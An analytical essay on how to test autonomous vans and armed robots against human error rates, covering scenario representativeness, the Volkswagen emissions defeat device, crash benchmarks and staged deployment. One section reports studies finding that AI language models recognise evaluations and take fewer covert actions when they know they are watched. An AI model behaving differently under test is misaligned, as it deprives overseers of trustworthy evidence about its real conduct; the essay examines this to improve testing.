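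Putting real people into a virtual street avoids both the danger and the need for a model of pedestrian behaviour. However, *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024) compared how 18 people behaved at a real crosswalk and at a virtual copy of it, and found that they were more cautious at the virtual one. If that holds generally, virtual tests will include too few of the risky crossings that a van has to handle on real streets.

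People also change their habits once they learn how a machine behaves. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a van in one encounter in 10,000, and the van fails to stop in one of every 1,000 such cases. That is 1 failure in 10 million encounters. If pedestrians learn that the van nearly always stops and step out ten times as often, the rate rises to 1 in a million, although the van has not changed. Tests on a closed course cannot detect this change, because the habit would form over months on the street. Enemies of an armed robot would have an even stronger reason to adapt to its behavior.

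### The mix of situations

IIHS found that automatic braking reduced pedestrian crashes on real roads by 27% overall, but had a negligible effect on dark roads. According to AAA, about 77% of the pedestrians killed by vehicles in the United States in 2023 died at night. A braking system that prevented 40% of pedestrian deaths by day and none by night would therefore prevent only about 9% of all pedestrian deaths, and a daytime test would greatly overstate its benefit. IIHS added a night test in 2022. Its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that more than half of the 23 vehicles in the first round earned only a basic score or no credit.

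Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to measure how well a set of test scenarios matches real use. They sort scenarios into categories, such as clear daytime driving on a quiet highway, and compare each category's share of the tests (*π*ₖ) with its share of real use (*θ*ₖ). One of their measures is the *total variation distance*,

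*D* = ½ Σ |*π*ₖ − *θ*ₖ|,

which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap at all. If half the van's tests are in narrow lanes but only 5% of its real deliveries are, *D* is 0.45. Since nobody knows the real shares exactly, they estimate them from limited observations together with prior beliefs. They then vary the strength of those beliefs and report a range for *D* instead of a single value.

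Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give an example with 32 categories and 1,600 scenarios, with extra weight on bad weather, night driving and other difficult conditions. They report a mismatch of between 0.0011 and 0.0045 between the test suite and real use. This low figure seems to result from how the example was set up. The mismatch roughly doubles whenever the assumed strength of the prior beliefs doubles, as expected if the observations of real use had the same proportions as the test suite. In that case, the method would mostly be comparing the suite with itself. Comparing the suite directly with the road frequencies they assume gives a mismatch of about 0.11. The method may still be useful, but it needs independent observations of the road. They acknowledge that test scenarios and estimates of real use often come from the same limited data, which can hide biases that both share.

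Even a close match between tests and use gives little reassurance about rare failures. If the machine's failure rate within each category is the same in tests and in use, the overall rates can differ by at most *D*. A value of 0.0045 therefore allows a difference of about 1 failure in 220 scenarios, which is far larger than a target failure rate of 1 in 10 million. Testers can reweight the results to correct a known mismatch between categories, but not a mismatch within a category, such as when the night tests took place on dry roads and the machine will also face glare on wet roads at night.

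### Systems that respond to signs of a test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to detect emissions tests. The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, and ran the full emissions controls only when these matched a laboratory test. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

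No amount of testing in the same laboratory would have revealed this. Volkswagen deliberately programmed its cars to recognize the test, but a machine that learns could come to depend on signs of a test without anyone intending it. For example, if engineers train the van on thousands of pictures of the standard dummy, it could learn to brake for the motor-driven sled under the dummy's feet.

AI language models can often recognise a test from its content. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that, given one test and one real case, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and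 people scored 0.92.

Recognising a test matters if it changes how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they are aware of being evaluated than when they are not. AISI's researchers suspected something similar of Claude Opus 5.5.

A clean test record can be much less informative if the system recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a system recognises 99% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Of 3,000 clean tests, only about 30 provide evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in that situation is then about 10%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 tests counted. Testers usually don't know which tests went unrecognised, or whether any did.

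### Evidence from an earlier setting

If the van has a clean record in one setting and moves to another, the assessor could give the earlier runs full, partial or no credit. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use conservative Bayesian inference to give partial credit. In their example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter without a failure and will now drive there, unchanged, in spring and summer.

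The assessor wants to show that the car fails in no more than 1 summer scenario in 1,000. Before counting any driving, the assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. In this example, dangerous conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, which supports the 90% figure. That figure is still a judgement, because a car that handles low summer sun especially badly could fail more often in summer even though dangerous conditions are less common then.

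Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 200 clean summer scenarios give a confidence of 84.4% without any winter record and about 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. They calculate that those 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Each further winter scenario adds less confidence, because winter driving cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

They omit the proof and refer to similar ones in earlier work. The formulas in one of those papers, *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), give slightly different results for the same inputs. Confidence rises from about 83% to 85%, and 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones. On either calculation, most of the old evidence is lost in the move.

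Under the same formulas, adding more old evidence eventually lowers confidence. With 200 summer scenarios, confidence peaks at about 86% after roughly 2,200 clean winter scenarios and falls to about 76% after 10,000. This happens because the least favourable prior allows for a car that is almost perfect in winter but just short of acceptable in summer, and a very long clean winter record makes that combination look more likely. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience does not support such a belief, but the assessor needs further evidence to exclude it because nothing the assessor has stated rules it out.

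The larger problem for staged testing is the assumption that the new setting is no worse, because stages run from easier settings to harder ones. An assessor who moves the van from an empty course to a street full of people can hardly be 90% confident that it will fail no more often there. If that confidence is between 20% and 80%, and the starting beliefs are the same as before, clean runs on the course do not raise the guaranteed confidence. With 1,000 clean course runs and 200 clean street scenarios, the formulas give about 76%, compared with 83% from the street scenarios alone. The closed course can still help by exposing faults or by supporting the initial 80% confidence, but the assessor cannot add its clean runs to those on the street.

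### Deliberately harsher tests

Testers could reverse the order of difficulty by making the tests harsher than real use. Salako and colleagues give two conditions under which the overall failure rate in use is no higher than in the tests. First, within each kind of situation, the test cases must vary as they do in real use, so that the machine's failure rate in that situation stays the same. Second, the situations where the machine fails more often must make up a larger share of the tests than of real use.

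The grocery van in the earlier example scrapes a car about 6 times in 10,000 deliveries. The rate is once in 10,000 on wide streets and once in 100 in narrow lanes, which make up 5% of its deliveries. If half the test deliveries are in narrow lanes, the rate in the tests is about 51 per 10,000. Any upper bound that the testers establish on that rate also holds in the town, where the rate is much lower.

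The argument fails if the testers are wrong about what is difficult. If the van does worse on wide streets, with the two rates swapped, the "harsh" tests still give 51 per 10,000 while real use gives 95. Testers can usually judge difficulty well for known hardware limits, such as brakes that fade when hot. For software faults, Salako and colleagues claim only that harsher tests give a higher failure rate on average across systems, not necessarily for the one under test, because experience with earlier systems shows which situations tend to cause failures.

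Testers can misjudge which conditions are hard for a machine, as the Honda's results show. A tester who wanted a hard night test would probably dress the dummy in black, since human drivers find dark clothing difficult to see. But under the brightest street lighting in the IIHS experiment, the Honda slowed by 39% on average for the dummy in black and did not slow for the one with reflective strips, which had seemed the safer clothing.

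Tests without people also break the condition that the failure rate in each situation stays the same, because dummies differ from people in how easily they are detected and how they move. To compensate, testers would need dummies that are harder to detect than people and move less predictably. They could check detection without exposing anyone to the new machine by fitting its sensors and software to a van with a human driver and comparing how far away it detects real pedestrians and dummies. This would not show how pedestrians react to a van that drives itself.

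If a machine can detect that it is being tested, harsher tests do not solve the problem and may make it worse, because a long series of emergencies is nothing like an ordinary day's driving. Testers would also need either tests that the machine cannot distinguish from ordinary use or measurements from real use, like those that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating.

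## Which human error rate is the standard, and is matching it enough?

A tester who has measured the grocery van's failure rate correctly still needs a human rate to compare it with. Researchers have to calculate that rate from police files, mileage estimates and surveys, and can reach very different figures for the same drivers.

### Building a human benchmark

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) describes how easy it is to calculate the human rate incorrectly. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.86 per million miles. But most crashes involve more than one vehicle, and counting the 10.5 million vehicles in those crashes gives 3.29 per million miles. The vehicle count is the right comparison for a driverless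 fleet, because its operator counts every crash that any of its cars is in. A fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would look 35% worse than people on the crash count and 24% better on the vehicle count. The paper names five earlier studies that wrongly used the crash count.

Unreported crashes are harder to correct for. Until 2025, operators of driverless cars in the United States had to report any contact that caused damage, while people often don't report a dented bumper. One government estimate is that police never hear of about 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes. A study that filmed volunteers driving put the damage-only figure at 84%. On ordinary streets, the human rate is 4.1 crashes per million miles in police records, 8.9 with the government's correction and 19.8 with the correction from the filmed drivers. A fleet with 12 minor crashes per million miles is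 therefore about a third worse than people under the government's correction and 39% better under the other.

Scanlon and colleagues work at Waymo, which looks safer when the human crash rate is higher, but they warn against relying on these corrected figures and prefer to compare severe crashes. Police miss fewer severe crashes, though San Francisco hospital records showed that 28% of severely injured pedestrians had no police report. Deaths rarely go unrecorded, but because they are rare, measuring their rate takes the most miles of driving.

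Researchers can also the exclude the machine's trivial crashes instead of raising the human count. For *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read operators' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, and they counted both, which nearly doubled the machines' total.

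The human benchmark depends as much on the area as on the definition. For 2022, Scanlon and colleagues give 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles for passenger vehicles on the streets of San Francisco County. Teoh and colleagues, who used the wider urban area and included all vehicles, give 2.55. A fleet with 3 crashes per million miles would crash about half as often as humans by the first benchmark and 18% more often by the second. On freeways, *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.4 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix.

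The human rate also changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives 1.13 American deaths per 100 million miles in 2018 and 1.34 in 2022, so a car with a rate of 1.2 would have failed in 2018 and passed in 2022 without any improvement. The standard also depends on which vehicles are counted. Kalra and Paddock included motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate, and leaving them out would make the standard stricter. Newer cars are also safer than older ones. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers but 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which implies that the newest cars have roughly 20% fewer claims than average.

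A driverless van has no driver to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared fairly serious crashes and found that 66% of the human-driven ones caused an injury, against 28% of the driverless ones. Among driverless cars with someone aboard, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Whether to correct for this depends on whether we are measuring injuries or driving ability. Fewer injuries benefit the public, but a van that injures fewer people because it is empty does not necessarily drive any better.

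### The average driver and the careful one

Any of these benchmarks can describe what people actually do, including when they are drunk or looking at a phone. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, observes that a car matching the average is, statistically, "somewhere between drunk and sober". He used a study that recorded more than 3,500 drivers to calculate a crash rate for what he calls the model driver, who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Model driving accounted for 12.3% of the 905 crashes and, by his estimate, 18.7% of the driving, so its crash rate was about two-thirds of the overall rate (0.123/0.187).

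The table compares a hypothetical car that has 15 crashes per million miles with several of Goodall's rates, which include bumps that cause no damage and so are much higher than police figures.

| Human standard | Crashes per million miles | The car's crashes by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 20.2 | 26% fewer |
| Sober | 20.1 | 25% fewer |
| Attentive | 13.5 | 11% more |
| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious | 13.5 | 11% more |
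| With a child in the rear seat | 6.7 | More than twice as many |

Limiting the comparison to sober drivers hardly changes the result, because drunk driving is a tiny share of all driving and most of these crashes are minor, but it matters far more for deaths. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If sober people drive nearly all the miles, leaving those crashes out lowers the human rate from 1.09 to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles and lengthens the zero-failure test from 275 million to about 466 million miles. These estimates are rough because alcohol does not cause every crash in which it is present.

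Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles meant to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The relevant section, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), does not give a crash rate. In its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government says that the careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, who may be careless, distracted or drunk. It proposes that automated vehicles should only have to match that higher standard. Some respondents thought this too low for machines that never tire, but the government replies that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard and that demanding one would delay the benefits.

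The standard the government chose is also hard to measure. Its call for evidence produced no clear definition, and Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, who studied public opinion for the government, also report the lack of one. The proposal is to judge a vehicle's behaviour under five headings, including control of the vehicle and anticipation of hazards, and the government expects vehicles that behave well to be safe overall. Driving tests for people rest on a similar assumption, but we have long experience of how people drive after they pass. A self-driving van might behave perfectly in front of an examiner and still have a fault that appears once in 10 million miles. Goodall's model driver at least provides a numerical standard that a test could show a vehicle fails to meet.

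### What armies record about soldiers' mistakes

Even the average error rate is unknown for soldiers. Setting a benchmark for an armed robot would require the number of mistaken decisions to fire and the total number of decisions, including those where a soldier could have fired but did not. Armies record casualties much more often than they record these decisions.

The share of deaths caused by friendly fire depends on how many soldiers the enemy kills as well as on how often soldiers make mistakes. In the 1991 Gulf War, 35 of the 148 Americans killed in action, or about 24%, died from friendly fire. If Iraqi forces had killed ten times as many Americans, the same 35 deaths would have been 3% of the total.

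Records of harm to civilians often differ. The American-led coalition against Islamic State acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths from its strikes in Iraq and Syria, while the monitoring group Airwars estimated at least 8,000. Even an agreed total would combine deaths caused by mistakes with deaths that commanders foresaw and accepted, and it would not show how many decisions led to them.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin drew on a 2006 US Army mental health survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% of those surveyed said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Fewer than half agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. Those who were very angry reported mistreatment more often. Arkin argued that a robot without anger, fear or a wish for revenge could behave better than soldiers do. Lin and colleagues adopted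 his aim of a machine that breaks the laws of war less often than people do, and wrote that this "appears to be a low standard to satisfy".

The survey is good evidence that soldiers misbehave, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it relies on what soldiers admitted and counts people rather than decisions. If each soldier met 100 civilians and each offender mistreated one, the rate would be 1 in 1,000 encounters. If each soldier met 1,000 civilians, it would be 1 in 10,000, and a robot would need ten times as many trials without an error to show that it matched the human rate. The survey also covered only deliberate abuse. A robot that never abuses anyone deliberately may still mistake a farmer with a shovel for a fighter, and the survey did not measure how often soldiers make that mistake.

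The 2008 standard is ambiguous because it compares the robot's average with the "typical" soldier. If 10% of soldiers commit all the abuse, the typical soldier commits none, and a robot would have to commit none to match that soldier. Matching the average over all soldiers would allow some abuse. Lin and colleagues probably meant the average, because they also ask for fewer mistakes than humans make in similar situations, but the worst soldiers raise that average and so make the standard easier to meet.

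### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that delaying the release of cars slightly safer than the chosen human benchmark would lead to more deaths. They modelled 500 possible futures for American roads, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They improve to about 90% safer by 2035, make up 80% of traffic after 40 years and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040. Drivers adopt them faster, within 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every future Kalra and Groves modelled, and in the short run in most of them.

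Very little of the benefit comes from the initial 10% safety advantage over human drivers. If such cars made up 5% of traffic in a country with 37,000 road deaths a year, they would save about 185 people a year. The large totals come from later improvement and wider use, so the argument assumes that cars improve faster once many of them are on the road. If developers could learn as much from simulators and small test fleets, waiting would lead to fewer additional deaths, and if the cars never improved, they would save few lives whenever they were deployed.

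The argument also assumes that someone knows the cars are 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, even a 20% improvement in deaths takes 11 billion miles to demonstrate with 80% power. Kalra said herself that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. She also feared that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right moment for release lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that her husband was co-founder and president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the work.)

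A lower failure rate reduces total harm only if use does not grow enough to offset it. Teoh and colleagues note that the benefit of robotaxis could shrink or reverse if they add traffic. The effect could be larger in war. Lin and colleagues worry that governments may enter conflicts more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. A robot that makes half as many mistakes per mission as a soldier still causes 50% more harm if it is sent on three times as many missions.

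### Harm to particular groups

Average risk can fall while some people become less safe. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 80 people inside vehicles and 20 on foot or on bicycles each year, and autonomous vehicles doing the same driving kill 20 inside and 40 outside. Total deaths fall by 40%, but twice as many pedestrians and cyclists die, and they gain nothing from the added safety inside vehicles. The Honda that failed to brake for reflective strips shows how this could happen, since road workers are among the people most likely to wear them.

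The British government intended to address this risk by including a principle of fairness, so that automated vehicles would not make things worse for vulnerable road users, according to PACTS (2024), a British road-safety organisation. Testing against such a condition takes much longer. Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied had about 4 reported crashes of all kinds per million miles, but only 0.05 that involved a cyclist. By the rule of three, a machine could show that it matched the overall rate with about 740,000 miles without a crash, but would need about 60 million miles without a cyclist crash to show that it matched the rate for cyclists. Waymo's rate for cyclists in the same study was based on three crashes, and the margin of error ran from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

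Crash severity raises the same difficulty. Scanlon and colleagues found in 2025 that fatal crashes more often involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or oncoming traffic than police-reported crashes in general do. An autonomous vehicle could lower its overall crash rate by avoiding most minor collisions in queues of traffic, yet be no better than people at avoiding fatal crashes.

Lin and colleagues partly anticipate the objection, because they require a robot to endanger civilians no more than human soldiers would, however many soldiers' lives it saves. That protects civilians as a whole, but it would still allow a robot that rarely shoots adults by mistake but often misjudges children, as long as the total risk to civilians is low enough.

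### Many copies of one flaw

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, whereas a thousand vans running the same software can all make the same mistake at once. If each of a thousand drivers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake on any day, there will be about one mistake a day, and a day with ten or more will come about once in 25,000 years. If a thousand vans instead share a flaw that low sun on wet roads triggers on one day in 1,000, the average is still one failure a day, but all thousand vans will fail on the same day about once every three years.

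This also undermines the test record. After 500 days without a failure, the operator has 500,000 failure-free van-days, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 failures per million. But the vans all faced the same weather, so there were only 500 independent trials, and the bound should be 6 per thousand. A fleet with this flaw has a 61% chance of getting through those 500 days without a failure, even though its true rate is 1 per thousand van-days, over 160 times the bound the operator would report. For real fleets, the number of independent trials lies between these two counts, since vans in different towns meet different conditions.

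Attackers can also exploit a weakness that every copy of a system shares. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a crash risk that autonomous vehicles might add. An enemy who discovers what makes one armed robot misidentify its targets could use the same trick on every robot of the same design.

One large advantage of shared software is that engineers can repair every copy after the first failure. Human drivers learn mostly from their own mistakes, and new drivers keep starting without that experience. Repairing every copy helps most when failures are far enough apart that someone can stop the fleet after the first. If a hundred armed robots misread the same uniform in one hour, a repair the next day would come too late to prevent the killings, which might already have provoked retaliation. A limit on the average error rate therefore needs to be paired with a limit on how much harm a single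 cause could do before people can intervene.

### Consent

People usually accept a risk more readily when they have chosen it. Lin and colleagues give the example of tobacco smoke, which is more objectionable to breathe second-hand than first-hand even if the danger is smaller. Civilians near an armed robot, like passive smokers, have not chosen the risk, so the standard should seemingly be stricter than matching the human error rate.

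Lin and colleagues reply that the laws of war only require armies to try to minimise harm to civilians, and that telling an enemy's civilians how likely they are to die could well look like an act of terrorism. But the law does not settle what is moral, and their own smoking example suggests that consent matters. A better defence of parity is that civilians never consented to human soldiers either. If a robot replaces a soldier and puts nobody at greater risk, civilians have little reason to prefer the soldier on grounds of safety. That defence works only if the risk falls for each group of civilians as well as on average, and if the robot replaces a soldier instead of adding to the fighting.

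### Responsibility

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow raised an objection that applies however low the failure rate is. He argued that if an autonomous robot commits what would be a war crime, neither the programmer nor the commander nor the robot can be held responsible, so using one is immoral. He does not object to autonomous machines in general, though. Goodall cites him and Mark Howard as arguing that driverless cars should become mandatory once they are safer than average for other road users.

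Lin and colleagues reply that the robot has what they call a "slave morality". It can choose how to pursue its goals but not the goals themselves, and they would not allow machine learning to change this. The robot is therefore a tool, and commanders are responsible for the tools they choose. But if the commander did not know about deliberate misprogramming or a manufacturing fault, the programmer or the manufacturer is to blame.

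This reply names someone to blame, but it is less clear that the person deserves it. Suppose a robot passes every stage, a commander sends it only where its testers approved, and it kills a family because of a pattern in its training that nobody suspected. Nobody deliberately misprogrammed the robot, and perhaps it had no manufacturing fault, so under this reply the commander is responsible for something no commander could have foreseen. Lin and colleagues themselves call it a "deep and vexing problem" to decide which risks of a robot are foreseeable.

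If testing shows that a robot wrongly fires in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, a commander who knows this can be held responsible for accepting that rate, much as an artillery officer is responsible for firing near a village with guns that sometimes miss. Sparrow could still object that being responsible for a rate is different from being responsible for a particular killing. When a human soldier wrongly kills someone, there is often a person who made that decision and can stand trial for it. Even if a robot were twice as accurate as a soldier, how much this difference should count against a lower number of deaths would remain a moral question.

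### How much safer the public wants machines to be

In surveys, people usually want automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers. Goodall describes a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin in which half would accept 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles from human drivers but only 0.028, a seventh as many, from automated vehicles. The researchers concluded that people would tolerate automated vehicles that were 75 to 80% safer than human drivers and would broadly accept them at 99%. In another survey, of 504 people recruited online, two-thirds wanted an automated vehicle to drive more safely than they did. Most wanted it to match the safest 5% of drivers, a standard that is hard to convert into a crash rate because many people never crash.

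These answers are weak evidence of a precise threshold. The Tianjin survey gave respondents human crash rates about a quarter of the American figures Goodall checked them against. In the online survey, 81% of respondents rated themselves safer than the median driver, so "safer than me" means something different to each of them. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that 92% of British respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on the country's roads in 2023, and that the average guess was less than half the official figure. Someone who thinks the roads are half as dangerous as they are, and wants machines to halve that danger again, is unknowingly asking for a 75% reduction.

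## When may limited use among people begin, and how fast may it grow?

The grocery van has to be allowed onto public streets before anyone can show that it meets whatever human benchmark the regulator chooses. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes this form of the first-generation problem as circular, because wide use is hard to justify while safety is in doubt, and only wide use can remove that doubt. Developers usually begin with a few vehicles and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. The risk depends on how likely the original safety argument is to be wrong and how quickly the fleet grows.

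### Doubt about the safety argument

Suppose engineers conclude that a new airliner will crash at most once in 10 million flights. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, works out what a passenger on an early flight should make of this. In his example, the engineers' conclusion is right for 90% of new models, but the other 10% are much worse and crash once in 100 flights. A passenger who can't tell which kind of model this is faces a risk of up to

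0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000.

Nearly all of this risk comes from the second term. If the engineers improved their figure to 1 in 10 billion, the passenger's risk would still be about 1 in 1,000, but halving the doubt would halve the risk.

The 10% is illustrative and far too pessimistic for real airliners, but careful safety arguments do sometimes fail. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. They expect companies and regulators to want to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly, because the calculation depends on both.

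Strigini suggests adding a *backup claim*, an upper bound that holds even if the main argument is wrong. If engineers can show that even a bad model would crash at most once in 10,000 flights, the early passenger's risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. Testing without people is well suited to supporting such a claim. On a closed course, 30,000 varied encounters without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the van fails at most once in 10,000 encounters, though the course can't show that it fails only once in 10 million. The claim still depends on the results holding on the street.

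Flights without a crash then reduce the doubt, but slowly. A model that crashes once in 100 flights would almost certainly crash within 1,000 flights, so 1,000 flights without a crash make that rate very unlikely. The worst remaining possibility is a model that crashes about once in 1,000 flights. Allowing for that possibility, the risk on the next flight is at most about 1 in 25,000, which is much lower than before but still about 400 times the engineers' figure.

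### The confidence horizon

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how much further a vehicle with a record of safe operation can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit. They call this amount the confidence horizon. A mishap is any event the assessor wants to avoid, such as a fatal crash, if a fault in the driving system's design causes it. Crashes caused by worn tyres or by reckless drivers in other cars do not count.

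The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference, so the assessor has to supply only one number, *P*, which is their confidence before the van enters service that it has no dangerous fault. A van without such a fault never has a mishap. The failure rate of a faulty van is unknown, but Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) proved in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that the least favourable assumption is a single rate for every faulty van.

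Let *x* be the chance that a faulty van would have got through the record so far without a mishap. To get through *k* times as much operation again, it would have to survive *k* + 1 times the record in total, which has probability *x*ᵏ⁺¹. By Bayes' rule, the chance of no mishap in the further operation is

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*].

If *x* is close to 0, the fault would already have caused a mishap, so the clean record is very reassuring. If *x* is close to 1, the fault causes mishaps so rarely that the next stretch is probably safe as well. The worst value lies in between. For *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 5 it is about 0.69, which gives

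(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.108) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.690) = 0.94.

Suppose the van has driven 100,000 miles without a mishap and is about to drive another 500,000. The most worrying fault is then one that causes a mishap about once in 270,000 miles. It had a 69% chance of staying hidden so far, but has only a 16% chance of staying hidden over the next 500,000 miles. Whatever the true failure rate, the chance of a mishap over those miles is at most 6%. An observer with no prior knowledge, using Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula, would give the van only a one in six chance of driving them without a mishap.

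The table shows how much prior confidence an assessor needs for three levels of safety, according to Bishop and colleagues' calculations.

| Further operation, compared with the record | 90% chance of no mishap | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times as much | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| The same amount | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| One-fifth as much | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| One twenty-fifth as much | 1% | 7% | 53% |

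The argument for expanding in small steps is that an assessor who predicts safety only a short way ahead can start from serious doubt and rely mostly on the record, while one who predicts far ahead relies almost entirely on prior confidence.

An assessor who assumes that a faulty van is equally likely to have any failure rate from 0 to 100% can badly underestimate the risk. The assumption seems cautious because the average rate is 50%, but a van that bad would have a mishap almost at once, so even a short clean record seems to rule out nearly every fault. After 1,000 clean trips, with *P* = 0.9, this assumption puts the chance of a mishap in the next 5,000 trips at about 1 in 11,000, while the least favourable assumption puts it at 6 in 100.

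Justifying the value of *P* is much harder than doing the calculation. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that support could come from a company's use of the same process on similar products that proved free of faults, or from evidence that its checks catch a high share of faults. They admit that nobody can be certain a past product had no faults, and that evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available. Costly development doesn't guarantee a reliable product either. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

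### How growth shortens the horizon

The horizon is an amount of operation, so a larger fleet uses it up sooner. If the fleet stays the same size and *k* is 5, two clean months justify another ten. If the operator keeps adding vans at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of the time *t* since the first van started. The horizon ends when total operation reaches *k* + 1 times its present amount, which happens when the time elapsed has grown by a factor of √(*k* + 1). The further time available is therefore

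(√(*k* + 1) − 1) × *t*,

or about 1.45*t* when *k* is 5. For example, an operator who adds ten vans a month has about 720 van-months of operation after a year. The horizon is 3,600 more. The 120 vans would take 30 months to use that up if the operator stopped adding vans, but the growing fleet does so in about 17. The monthly number of new vans makes no difference to this result, as long as it stays constant.

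A sudden expansion shortens the horizon. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a factory has supplied vehicles at a constant rate for five years, and the horizon is 7.2 years. If a second, identical factory opens, the horizon drops to 5.8 years. If production quadruples instead, the horizon drops to 4.5 years and takes three more clean years to recover.

Under the same formula, the horizon never gets longer for a fleet that doubles every period, because its total operation also doubles every period and so always reaches six times the present amount in about 2.6 periods. If the fleet doubles every six months, the horizon stays at about 15 and a half months, however many clean years the fleet has had. An operator that grows this way has to rely on each new batch of vehicles for evidence that the previous expansion was safe.

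Growing a fleet in steps keeps the horizon longer, which leaves more time to notice a problem. Bishop and colleagues describe a pilot with five vehicles that runs for two years, after which ten vehicles enter service every month. The horizon would be ten years if the fleet stayed at five vehicles, but it is about ten months once production starts. If the operator instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

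### Mines and public roads

Bishop and colleagues distinguish two extremes. One is a small number of vehicles doing a well-understood job in a protected place, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, a heavy truck in an open-cast mine or a driverless metro train. The other is a car that can drive itself anywhere and is for sale to millions of people.

A high *P* is plausible for the truck in the mine because its operator can add a safety monitor simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. The fleet is small and the job changes little. If *k* is 5 and the trucks should last 30 years, five clean years are enough to cover the remaining 25.

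An assessor can at most be fairly confident that a car for general sale has a very low failure rate. Hardly anyone would claim that it has no dangerous fault, because dangerous situations in traffic can be too complex for a simple monitor, and a car that braked at every doubt would be useless. Bishop and colleagues treat a very low failure rate as equivalent to zero for a short period, because even a faulty car with such a rate would be unlikely to have a mishap in that time.

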